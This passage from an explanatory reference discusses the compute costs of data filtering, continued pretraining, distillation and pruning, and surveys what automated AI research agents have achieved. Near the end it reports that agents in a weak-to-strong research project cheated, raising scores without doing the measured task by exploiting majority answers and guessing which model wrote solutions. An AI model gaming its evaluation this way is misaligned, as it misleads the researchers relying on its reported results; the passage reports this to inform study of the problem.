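| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these rules and similar ones) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (also removes duplicates and text that a classifier scores as poor) | 2.1% |

They then trained models of different sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text when it ran out. They compared the models' average loss on three fixed collections of other text.

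The unfiltered text was the worst choice when compute was low, but models with 330 million weights or more did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions after enough training. The smallest model, with 15 million weights, never did as well on it as on the four larger filtered versions.

When Mohri and colleagues added documents made of random invented words to the training data, large models still came close to the loss they reached without them. The researchers also added ordinary web pages with the words in random order, and a 330-million-weight model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the clean sample. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can process bad text in components that don't interfere with the rest,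 and they proved something similar for a very simple linear model.

When more text is available, training on unfiltered text takes far more compute to beat training on filtered text, because a developer with plenty of good text has less need of the bad. For a model with 1 billion weights, unfiltered text gave better results after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on everything would beat RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Until training runs reach that scale, they expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since the largest sample was 24,000 times smaller, and the experiments covered neither mixtures of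 experts nor post-training.

The gain from a filter therefore shrinks with scale, whereas the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows. A factor like 12.0, measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP, probably overstates how much compute the same data would save in a large run. This is good news for someone who holds the weights of a large model, because a poor filter would have hurt that model less than a small experiment would suggest.

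Mohri and colleagues don't expect making a model larger to help with false text. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital. To check how common such errors are, the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare web pages with questions from four MMLU subjects. In each subject, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. The check was brief, and rare errors could still affect what a model learns about particular facts.

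### Adding better text to a trained model

A holder who wants the benefit of better data can use continued pretraining, which usually goes like this:

1. Choose the model, preferably the base model, since post-training has already changed the finished one.
2. Collect and filter the new text, split it with the model's own tokenizer, and mix in some general text.
3. Restart the optimizer with small steps. Published weights usually come without the optimizer's running averages, and large steps can damage what the model knows.
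4. Train, and track the loss on text from the new field and on general text separately.
5. Repeat the post-training, because the extra training weakens the model's habits of answering questions and following instructions.

The amount of text in laboratories' own mid-training ranged from about 2.5% of the main stage's tokens for Olmo 3 7B to 40% for SmolLM3.

How many tokens an outsider can afford to train on depends mostly on how many of the model's weights are active for each token. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active weights, about 3% of its total. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, training it on a trillion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which costs roughly $430,000 if chips run at a quarter of peak speed and cost $2 an hour. The research group's $100,000 would pay for about 230 billion tokens, and the open-model developer's $2 million for about 4.6 trillion, assuming neither spends anything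 on experiments.

What those tokens achieve depends on how far the old mixture was from the better one. As a rough model, assume that only the overall share of each kind of text matters. If a source made up a share p of the original tokens and should have made up a larger share q, training on that source alone corrects the mixture at a retrofit cost of

r = (q − p) ÷ (1 − q)

Raising medical papers from 1% of the text to 2% takes about 1% of the original compute. Raising code from 10% to 30% takes 29%. Reducing a source's share is harder, because the owner can only dilute it with other text, at a cost of

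r = p ÷ q − 1

Halving the share of any source, however small, therefore takes as much compute as the original run, and no amount of dilution brings it to zero. Neither formula includes the order in which the model sees the text. Developers who leave their best text until last evidently think that late text affects the model more, and if they are right, the compute needed is lower than the formulas give.

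Continued pretraining works best for adding a field that the original developer neglected, such as a programming language, a specialist subject or a human language with little text on the web. It is a poor way to get the gain from a mixture that is better across the board. The compute needed for that is better estimated by the optimizer's formula, 1 − 1/g, where g is the gain. With a gain of 12, the retrofit would take 92% of the compute of a new pretraining run. Gaps that wide are rare, though, because a model trained in 2025 already has most of the progress made since 2019.

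Forgetting also limits continued pretraining. Training changes the weights that hold the model's existing knowledge, so a model trained only on code for a trillion tokens may get worse at history or French. Mixing in the original data reduces forgetting, but outsiders who have the weights usually don't have that data. They can substitute public web text, which preserves general abilities better than it preserves what the model learned only from the developer's private data.

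Training from scratch on the better mixture would avoid both problems, but it is hard to say how much better the result would be. The filtering experiments and the Dwarkesh Podcast's comparison all started from random weights, so they measured the benefit of better data for a new model, not how much of that benefit an existing model could gain through continued pretraining. A direct test would train one model on old data and then on new data, and compare it with a model of the same design trained only on new data with the same total compute. The test would need to cover several model sizes, since the harm from the old data probably shrinks as models grow.

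### Cursor and Kimi

A well-funded company can build on another company's base model, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor did not mention the base at launch, and some users complained when they found out. Both companies then confirmed it. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had added continued pretraining and reinforcement learning under an authorized commercial partnership.

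Before training, Cursor compared three open models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the team tested the models' knowledge with questions about software that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. It ignored coding-agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can change those skills drastically. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of the questions correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 68.9%. DeepSeek's model was better at predicting Cursor's own code, but Kimi was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

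Continued pretraining then had three phases. Most of the compute went on sequences of 32,000 tokens, mainly code. A shorter phase extended this to 256,000 tokens so that the model could work with long files and histories, and a brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks came last. Reinforcement learning followed. Cursor compared the result with Kimi K2.5 on three coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 |
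|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own tasks) | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's improvement is largest on Cursor's own benchmark and, if Moonshot's figure is right, almost zero on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor doesn't separate the effect of continued pretraining from that of reinforcement learning. The best evidence that continued pretraining mattered is the experiment with a smaller Qwen model, in which more of it led to higher rewards during reinforcement learning. All three benchmarks test coding, so they can't show whether Composer 2 lost abilities in other areas.

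The retrofit also took a lot of compute. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as Kimi's, a retrofit cost of 3. DeepSeek's conversion to sparse attention took about 6% as many tokens as the original pretraining. For the next version, Composer 2.5, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put 85% of the compute into further training and reinforcement learning, which implies a retrofit cost of about 5.7. Reinforcement learning may account for most of this, but the figures don't separate it from the further training. The case shows that a company can greatly improve an open model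 by using much more compute than the original run, but it provides little evidence about what a small compute budget would achieve.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company switched its continued pretraining from AdamW, which it used for Composer 2, to Muon. Moonshot had pretrained Kimi K2 with Muon, so the switch matched the optimizer to the one used for the original weights. Cursor also trained on 25 times as many synthetic coding tasks, so the better scores don't show how much Muon contributed.

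Both Composer models started from the same Kimi checkpoint, but Cursor, working with SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, began training its next model from random weights. That model is much larger and uses ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* gives the factor as ten to twenty. If Kimi's share of Composer 2.5's compute was 15%, ten times the total is about 67 times the compute used for the Kimi base. At that ratio, a fresh run should beat the old base even with a somewhat worse recipe. Continuing with Kimi would also mean keeping its size, which is too small for that much compute under the Chinchilla rule.

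## Distillation and smaller runs as cheaper ways to use a recipe

Cursor could replace its old base model because it had the compute for a much larger run. Someone with less compute can still use a new recipe by training a smaller model on the outputs of a model they already have. Researchers call this distillation, with the existing model as the teacher and the smaller one as the student. The student can have a new architecture and optimizer, since its weights don't have to match the teacher's.

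### What the student trains on

In ordinary pretraining, the model learns from the one token that actually came next. After "The capital of Australia is", the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to "Canberra". A teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 90% for "Canberra", 6% for "Sydney" and almost nothing for "banana". These probabilities are known as soft targets, and the student trains to minimize

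loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

where the sum runs over all tokens a, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. One popular explanation for why this works is that the wrong answers carry information too, for example that Sydney is a more sensible mistake than banana. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, list several other explanations and note that researchers have not settled on one.

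Soft targets work directly only if the teacher and student use the same vocabulary. A student with a new tokenizer can instead train on text the teacher writes, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. The teacher can also grade existing web pages, so the student trains only on the better ones.

With soft targets, the compute for D tokens is roughly

compute = 6 × N_S × D + 2 × N_T × D

where N_S and N_T are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher. The second term is the cost of running the teacher over the same text, which takes a third as much compute per weight as training does. The teacher's own pretraining doesn't appear, because the holder already has the result. The student is also smaller than the teacher and usually sees far fewer tokens, so the total can be a tiny share of what the teacher took.

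### Cutting a model down and retraining it

According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a 2019 model distilled from Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer weights and took 3% of the compute.

Nvidia's Minitron models start from part of the teacher instead of from random weights. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, ran 1,024 text samples through a 15-billion-weight teacher and measured how strongly each attention head, MLP unit and embedding channel responded. They pruned (deleted) the least active ones and trained what was left on the teacher's soft targets.

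| | Nemotron-4 15B (teacher) | Minitron 8B (student) | Nemotron-3 8B (from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 8 trillion | 94 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.6 | 63.8 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 84.6 | 80.7 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 58.8 | 52.6 | 52.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 35.4 | 31.6 | 20.7 |

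Nemotron-3 8B belongs to an older generation, so some of the gap between the two smaller models comes from its recipe and data.

The student, Minitron 8B, used 40 times fewer tokens than Nemotron-3 8B. Nvidia's figure leaves out running the teacher. With that included, Minitron 8B took about 25 times less compute than Nemotron-3 8B and about 1% as much as its teacher's pretraining. Nvidia also calculated that pruning would cut the compute for training a whole family of 15-, 8- and 4-billion-weight models by only a factor of 1.8, since somebody still has to pretrain the largest, though anyone who already has that model can skip this step.

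To find out which part of the method mattered, the team trained several 4-billion-weight models. One that started from random weights scored 26% on MMLU after 400 billion tokens, about what guessing among four choices would get. A pruned model with ordinary training did no better after 150 billion tokens. A pruned model trained on the teacher's soft targets reached 38% after 100 billion tokens, using the same compute as the 150 billion tokens of ordinary training. Pruning in two steps, from 15 to 8 billion weights and then to 4 billion, raised the score to 42%.

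Nvidia had the teacher's original training data, which outsiders usually lack. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, found that a teacher gives worse guidance on unfamiliar text. They first trained the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of their own data, a step they call teacher correction. This let them distill models from Meta and Mistral without those companies' private training data.

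They cut Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size in two ways. Narrowing every layer lowered its MMLU score from 65.3 to 60.5 and its GSM8K score from 48.6 to 41.2. Removing half the layers instead lowered the scores to 58.7 and 16.8. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested the model with half the layers separately and found that it kept less than half of the original's GSM8K score and about a third of its score on a coding test. Post-training recovered much of the loss. After fine-tuning that included mathematics, the model with half the layers reached 71.1 on GSM8K, against 83.8 for Meta's own post-trained version of the original.

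*UniComp* (2026) estimates that the whole procedure for one of these 4-billion-weight models, which uses 194 billion tokens including teacher correction, takes 2.3 to 7.5 days on 256 H100s. That is 14,000 to 46,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $28,000 to $92,000 at $2 an hour, within the research group's budget.

Mistral, a French AI company, has used the same approach on a larger scale. In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) describe cutting a 24-billion-weight model to 14 billion weights, then 8 billion, then 3 billion, with distillation after each cut. They trained the smaller models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3.

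| Test | Parent (24B) | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MBPP (coding) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

By the formula above, the 14-billion-weight model took about 1.3 to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost roughly $300,000 to $900,000. The open-model developer could afford that.

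### When the student has a new architecture

Pruning keeps the parent's architecture, so the Minitron savings don't carry over to a student with a substantially different design. That student has to start mostly from random weights, which is a much worse starting point. In a short test by Muralidharan and colleagues, a pruned model had a loss of 2.05 after 1.8 billion tokens, and a model of similar size that started from random weights had a loss of 3.95.

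Nvidia did a new pretraining run when it changed architecture. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model that combines attention with Mamba layers, which, like linear attention, keep a running summary of earlier tokens. Nvidia pretrained a 12-billion-weight version on 20 trillion tokens before pruning and distilling it to 9 billion weights.

How much the parent's weights help also depends on how much of the parent is kept. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, pretrained a model of 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, removed half of the weights, and trained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. With one of Nvidia's pruning methods, the pruned model averaged 66.3% over eight tests. Models of the same shape that started from random weights averaged 59.9% when trained on the same 50 billion tokens and 67.5% when trained on all 250 billion.

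Pruning does clearly better in the comparison at 50 billion tokens, which is the relevant one for someone who already holds the parent. But its advantage shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more weights, and it had almost vanished at 81%. Turning a trillion-weight model into one of 10 billion weights would mean removing 99%. If the trend holds for larger models, the old weights would be almost useless as a starting point, and the student would have to rely on the teacher's outputs.

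Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation without pruning, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. Distillation beat ordinary pretraining when the teacher already existed and the student's compute stayed below a threshold, which was higher for larger students. Ordinary pretraining did better above that threshold, or when the compute total included training a teacher for just one student.

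### Growing a larger model from a smaller one

Researchers can also build a larger model from a smaller trained one by widening its layers or adding new ones, often copies of existing layers, and then continuing pretraining. *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (2022) used growth steps that leave the loss unchanged when the model grows, and reached the same final loss as ordinary training with less compute. *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (2023) used about 100 training steps to learn how to map the small model's weights onto the large one. Starting from models half the size, this saved 44.7% of the FLOP for BERT-Base and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium.

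There is little evidence on growing larger models. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) reports a speed-up of 54.6% for a 7-billion-weight model, measured at 300 billion tokens. It also notes that developers rarely use growth for large language models. The one large example it identifies, FLM-101B, has no counterpart trained from scratch, so the compute saved by growing it is unknown.

Growing an existing model into a larger one helps someone who can already afford a large run. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with twice as many weights should also train on about twice as much text, which takes about four times the compute. Even with a 44.7% saving, doubling an existing model's size would take about 2.2 times as much compute as its original pretraining.

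### Why students seldom overtake their teachers

A student trained only to reproduce the teacher's probabilities also learns the teacher's errors. In the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their experiments, a student with unlimited size and data ends up with the teacher's loss. Training on real text doesn't have this limit, so with enough size and data, ordinary pretraining reaches a lower loss than distillation.

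A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because a small student can't match the predictions of a much more capable model. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Mistral's team also saw it in pretraining, where their 14-billion-weight student did better with its 24-billion-weight parent as the teacher than with Mistral Medium 3, a much stronger model. In post-training, Medium 3 was the better teacher.

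A new recipe mostly helps by reducing the compute needed to run a model of a given quality. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason this compute has fallen about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them.

Students sometimes beat their teachers on particular skills. Mistral's 14-billion-weight model scored 67.6 on MATH, almost 12 points above its parent's base model. But Mistral's team found that a post-trained teacher makes students much better at mathematics and code, so the student probably gained some abilities that the parent also acquires in post-training. Every student was worse than the parent on factual recall, where a post-trained teacher made almost no difference.

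Nvidia's 8-billion-weight student of the 12-billion-weight Mistral NeMo scored 36.2 on HumanEval, against 23.8 for its teacher, and about two points higher on GSM8K. It scored lower on three tests of common sense and science. The student had trained on 380 billion tokens of Nvidia's curated data, which may explain its lead. Training the teacher on 100 billion of those tokens, a step called teacher correction, didn't improve its HumanEval score, but that step used small updates that change a model little.

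Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students reach a lower loss than their teachers. They call this weak-to-strong generalization, the term for a strong student learning from a weaker teacher. It could help a holder whose new model has more capacity than the old one, but not a holder distilling a frontier model into a small student.

A student can also learn from the teacher's best work instead of its typical work. If the teacher spends a long time on each problem and the student trains on the final answers, the student can learn to produce in one quick attempt answers that took the teacher many steps. Where answers are easy to check, the holder can discard the wrong ones before training. The student's answers may then be better than the teacher's quick answers, though the teacher can usually still do better by thinking for longer.

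### The break-even condition with a teacher

Without a teacher, a fresh run with compute c beats a model trained with C₀ if g × c > C₀, where g is the gain from the better recipe. A teacher changes this in two ways. Each FLOP spent on the student is worth more, by a factor t. But only a share s of the budget goes to the student, because the rest pays for running the teacher:

s = 3 N_S ÷ (3 N_S + N_T)

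The condition becomes

g × t × s × c > C₀

This example uses invented values for g and t. The held model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4, and the budget is 10²⁵ FLOP. The new recipe has a gain of 3, distillation makes each FLOP worth 10, and the student has a third as many weights as the teacher, so half the budget goes to the student. The run is then worth 3 × 10 × ½ × 10²⁵, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the old recipe. That is 30% of the held model's compute, compared with 6% without a teacher. Distillation lowers the gain needed to break even from 50 to 10.

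A recipe with a gain of 10 would probably still not be enough, because t shrinks as the student catches up with the teacher. It is large while the student is far behind and falls below 1 once the student would learn more from real text. To go beyond the teacher's general ability, the holder has to train on something other than the teacher's predictions, and the gain needed moves back toward 50.

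## What automated AI researchers have found, sorted by what it takes to use it

People made almost all of the discoveries described so far, including Muon and sparse attention, but AI agents have begun to make some too. An automated AI researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and judges machine-learning experiments with little human direction. Most of the published results come from agents that speed up the training of small models, write faster kernels or look for better ways to fine-tune. Someone who has a trained model can use a faster kernel immediately and a better fine-tuning method at low cost. A faster training recipe for a small model mostly helps the next training run.

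### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who also created nanochat, announced the results of a system he called autoresearch. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edits one file of training code, trains a small model within a fixed time limit, and keeps the edit if a single metric improves. Over two days it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped.

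The model in those experiments had 12 layers. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer model, which cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is good evidence that the agent had not just tuned the code to one small model, though a 24-layer model is still tiny compared with those that large laboratories train.

Blockchain News, an aggregator that summarized Karpathy's posts, lists some of the changes, and they differ in how much use they are to someone with a trained model:

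- A better way of choosing the initial random weights is useless for a model that already has its weights.
- New settings for AdamW and weight decay also work in further training. But the whole set of changes has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.12, and by the optimizer formula, catching up with a gain of that size takes 11% of the original compute. For a model of Grok 4's size, that would be about $53 million, if the gain were the same at that size.
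- A number that sharpens the attention scores is easy to add to an existing model. If it starts at 1, the model computes what it did before, and further training can then adjust it. Karpathy measured its benefit only in models that had it from the start.

In a separate run of 83 experiments, which Garry's List reproduces as a chart, the automated researcher kept 15 changes, nearly all to hyperparameters. One halved the batch size, the amount of text per training step, so that the model could take more steps in the time allowed. That makes sense for a test lasting a few minutes on one chip, but large developers usually prefer bigger batches.

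Karpathy agreed on Hacker News that the agent tends toward something like hyperparameter tuning unless it has more specific instructions. For a second round, he told it to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun. The time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65, and this time part of the gain came from two additions to the architecture, both based on ideas the agent borrowed from people.

Some commenters in that thread argued that Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try, would have found most of the changes faster. Karpathy replied that his agent can rewrite any part of the code and learns from its earlier experiments. Neither side offered a comparison of the two methods. Another commenter worried that very short runs favor changes that help early in training but hurt later. The 24-layer test partly addresses this concern,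 but only for runs of about two hours.

The same dispute came up when critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered neural architecture search, an older family of methods that automatically look for better model designs, along with other automated tuning methods that Google and Microsoft have used for years. Kahn explains that those methods mostly try random variations or evolve earlier designs, whereas an agent can read papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy called the older neural architecture search useless by comparison. The search method makes no difference to someone with a trained model, because the old weights still have to fit the new design.

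Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, reports a larger gain on the same kind of task. By the company's own figures, in slides published by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had reduced nanochat's prediction error to 0.9372 bits per byte. Recursive's system reduced it to 0.9109, and needed 1.3 times less training time to match the earlier error.

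Part of Recursive's improvement came from a new component that looks up pairs and triples of neighboring tokens in a table and feeds the result into attention. The table is hashed, so many different pairs share each entry, because a separate entry for every possible pair would take too much memory. A trained model's owner could add such a table with every entry set to zero, which would leave the output unchanged, and then fill the table through further training. If that worked as well as training with the table from the start, catching up with a gain of 1.3 would take 23% of the original compute.

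Kahn also reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left autoresearch running overnight on a model that uses the company's internal data. Lütke reported a 19% performance gain after 37 experiments. Kahn doesn't describe the changes, so this result can't be sorted by what it takes to use it.

### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the competition that produced Muon, has the longest public record of people and agents working on the same problem. Competitors race to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100s. Because the target is fixed, a new record produces an equally good model in less time, which doesn't directly benefit someone who already has the model.

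METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, studied the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. With the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the study's author rated how deep each idea was, from shallow (such as changing a setting) through moderate and deep to breakthrough, the rating for Muon. The official history credits four records to an AI agent, each time together with a person:

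| Agent system | What it changed | Use to someone with a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | How the chips share the work; gates on connections that skip layers | Faster software helps further training; the gates need training |
| Locus | A kernel that calculates the loss | Only in further training |
| Aster | How kernels read and write memory | In further training, and possibly in running the model |
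| Station | A higher minimum learning rate; short sequences early in training | Almost none, because both shape a whole run |

(The last column uses this reference's classes and is not from METR.) Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and each idea came from existing work. This is weak evidence that agents lack depth, because a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. Shallow and moderate changes together account for about 21 of the 31-fold speedup in this competition, and one person gained 30% by switching to a newly released attention library.

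The records don't show how many failed attempts came before each success, how much compute the agents used or how closely people guided them. METR therefore ran agents itself and, in a later study, compared them with people by cost. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget.

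To estimate how much human work the speedups took, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind each record. The two methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models each worked on the speedrun starting from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Their attempts cost up to $10,000 each, and experiments on 32 H100s usually accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost.

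GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR timed the final code again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, sped up training by about 1.5% and 1%, the equivalent of one or two human contributions. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
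|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are more efficient than METR estimates, the agents were worth very little. The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out much of the research that contributors drew on.

The speedrun's maintainer told METR he would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, but these made up only 60% of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8's best idea was to give a larger share of the training steps to the last stage, which uses long texts. This cut the schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390. GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that loads training text, a change the maintainer called the "coolest one". He rejected some changes because they worked only near the target loss of 3.28, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of it.

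The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would do less to help other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings. A shorter training schedule can't help a model that is already trained. The faster loading code is more general, but it saves time only during training.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the speedrun's optimizer track, each with eight H200 chips for up to eight days. The company says it has no strong conviction that methods from such a speedrun would work at scale or that developers would use them in real training. Even if a better optimizer did work at scale, developers could only use it through a new pretraining run.

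### Kernels and training code

Agents have produced their clearest commercial results in kernels. AlphaEvolve, a system at Google, has language models propose programs and an automated test score each one. An evolutionary procedure then picks the best programs for the models to build on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports four results from Google's own computing:

- A faster way to split up a large matrix multiplication made a kernel in Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
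- The FlashAttention kernel became up to 32.5% faster.
- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. It had been running for over a year.
- A change to an arithmetic circuit removed unnecessary bits, and Google put the new circuit into an upcoming version of its own AI chip.

The 23% kernel speedup saved only 1% of the training time, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it. A 1% cut would still save about $4.9 million on a run that cost as much as Grok 4's.

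Other people also need different things to use each of the four results. A better FlashAttention kernel works with any existing model that uses FlashAttention, if the owner has the right kind of chip. The 23% speedup is in code for Gemini on Google's hardware, so it helps outsiders only if Google publishes the method and it also works on their chips. The scheduling rule is useful to a company with large data centers and doesn't depend on any particular model. The circuit requires new chips, which makes it embodied progress in the economists' original sense.

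Meta has a similar system. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast on Meta's production workloads. In one case the agents combined a matrix multiplication with the normalization step that follows it, so the data could stay in the chip's fast on-board memory. Human experts might have thought of this, but finding the right sizes for the pieces takes a lot of trial and error, which the paper says automation shortened from weeks to hours. None of the tested configurations ran slower than before.

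*Aster* (2026) describes the system behind one of the speedrun records. Its developers also used it on a kernel from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins. After 70 rounds, the kernel ran in 1,114 microseconds on an H100, about 4% less than the 1,161 microseconds a rival automated system had reached. Those rounds started from the best program of an earlier 94-round attempt on a different software setup. Recursive's slides report that its system raised the best score on a broader test of 235 kernel-writing tasks from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated best possible performance.

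Kernels that make a model run faster are immediate discoveries. They don't make the model more capable, though its owner can use the saved compute for longer reasoning or more attempts.

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. According to Prime Intellect, the test runs on ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

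A laboratory should not expect a 52-fold speedup in its own training, because the test starts from very inefficient code. A laboratory that already runs its chips at a quarter of peak speed has far less room to improve. Faster training code is also of limited use to someone with a finished model, because it saves money only on training they still do.

### Fine-tuning methods

The best-documented result that works by further training of existing weights comes from a project on AI safety. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

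PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student scores no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

The strong model was Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion weights, and the teacher had 0.5 billion. The task was to judge which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. People still steered the project a little by assigning each agent a different research direction to start from. The agents did much better with these assignments, because without them they soon settled on a few similar ideas.

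The agents' methods can all be retrofitted to an existing model, with fine-tuning runs of under two hours each, at least at this size. One method, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using the weak model's confidence and the strong model's own prediction. It corrects the labels, fine-tunes the strong model on them, and repeats the process using what the fine-tuned model has learned.

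That method did not clearly work on a production model. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their setup was at fault, since they asked the model for its opinion in only one simple way. They describe transferring only this method to a production model, and it was not the one that scored 0.97. In tests on other tasks, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code.

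The agents also cheated, raising their scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they didn't need the weak teacher. On the coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which model was usually right. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to exploit, and used the other two tasks to check whether ideas transferred.

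In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude work on its own to train models to do better on public benchmarks for alignment failures such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. This is also post-training, so someone with a model's weights could apply a successful method without a new pretraining run.

### What the laboratories report about their own agents

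Only a small part of the research that agents do is published, and most of the rest happens inside companies. Anthropic has given the most detailed account of this internal work, but it is self-reported, and several of the measurements use Claude as the judge. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

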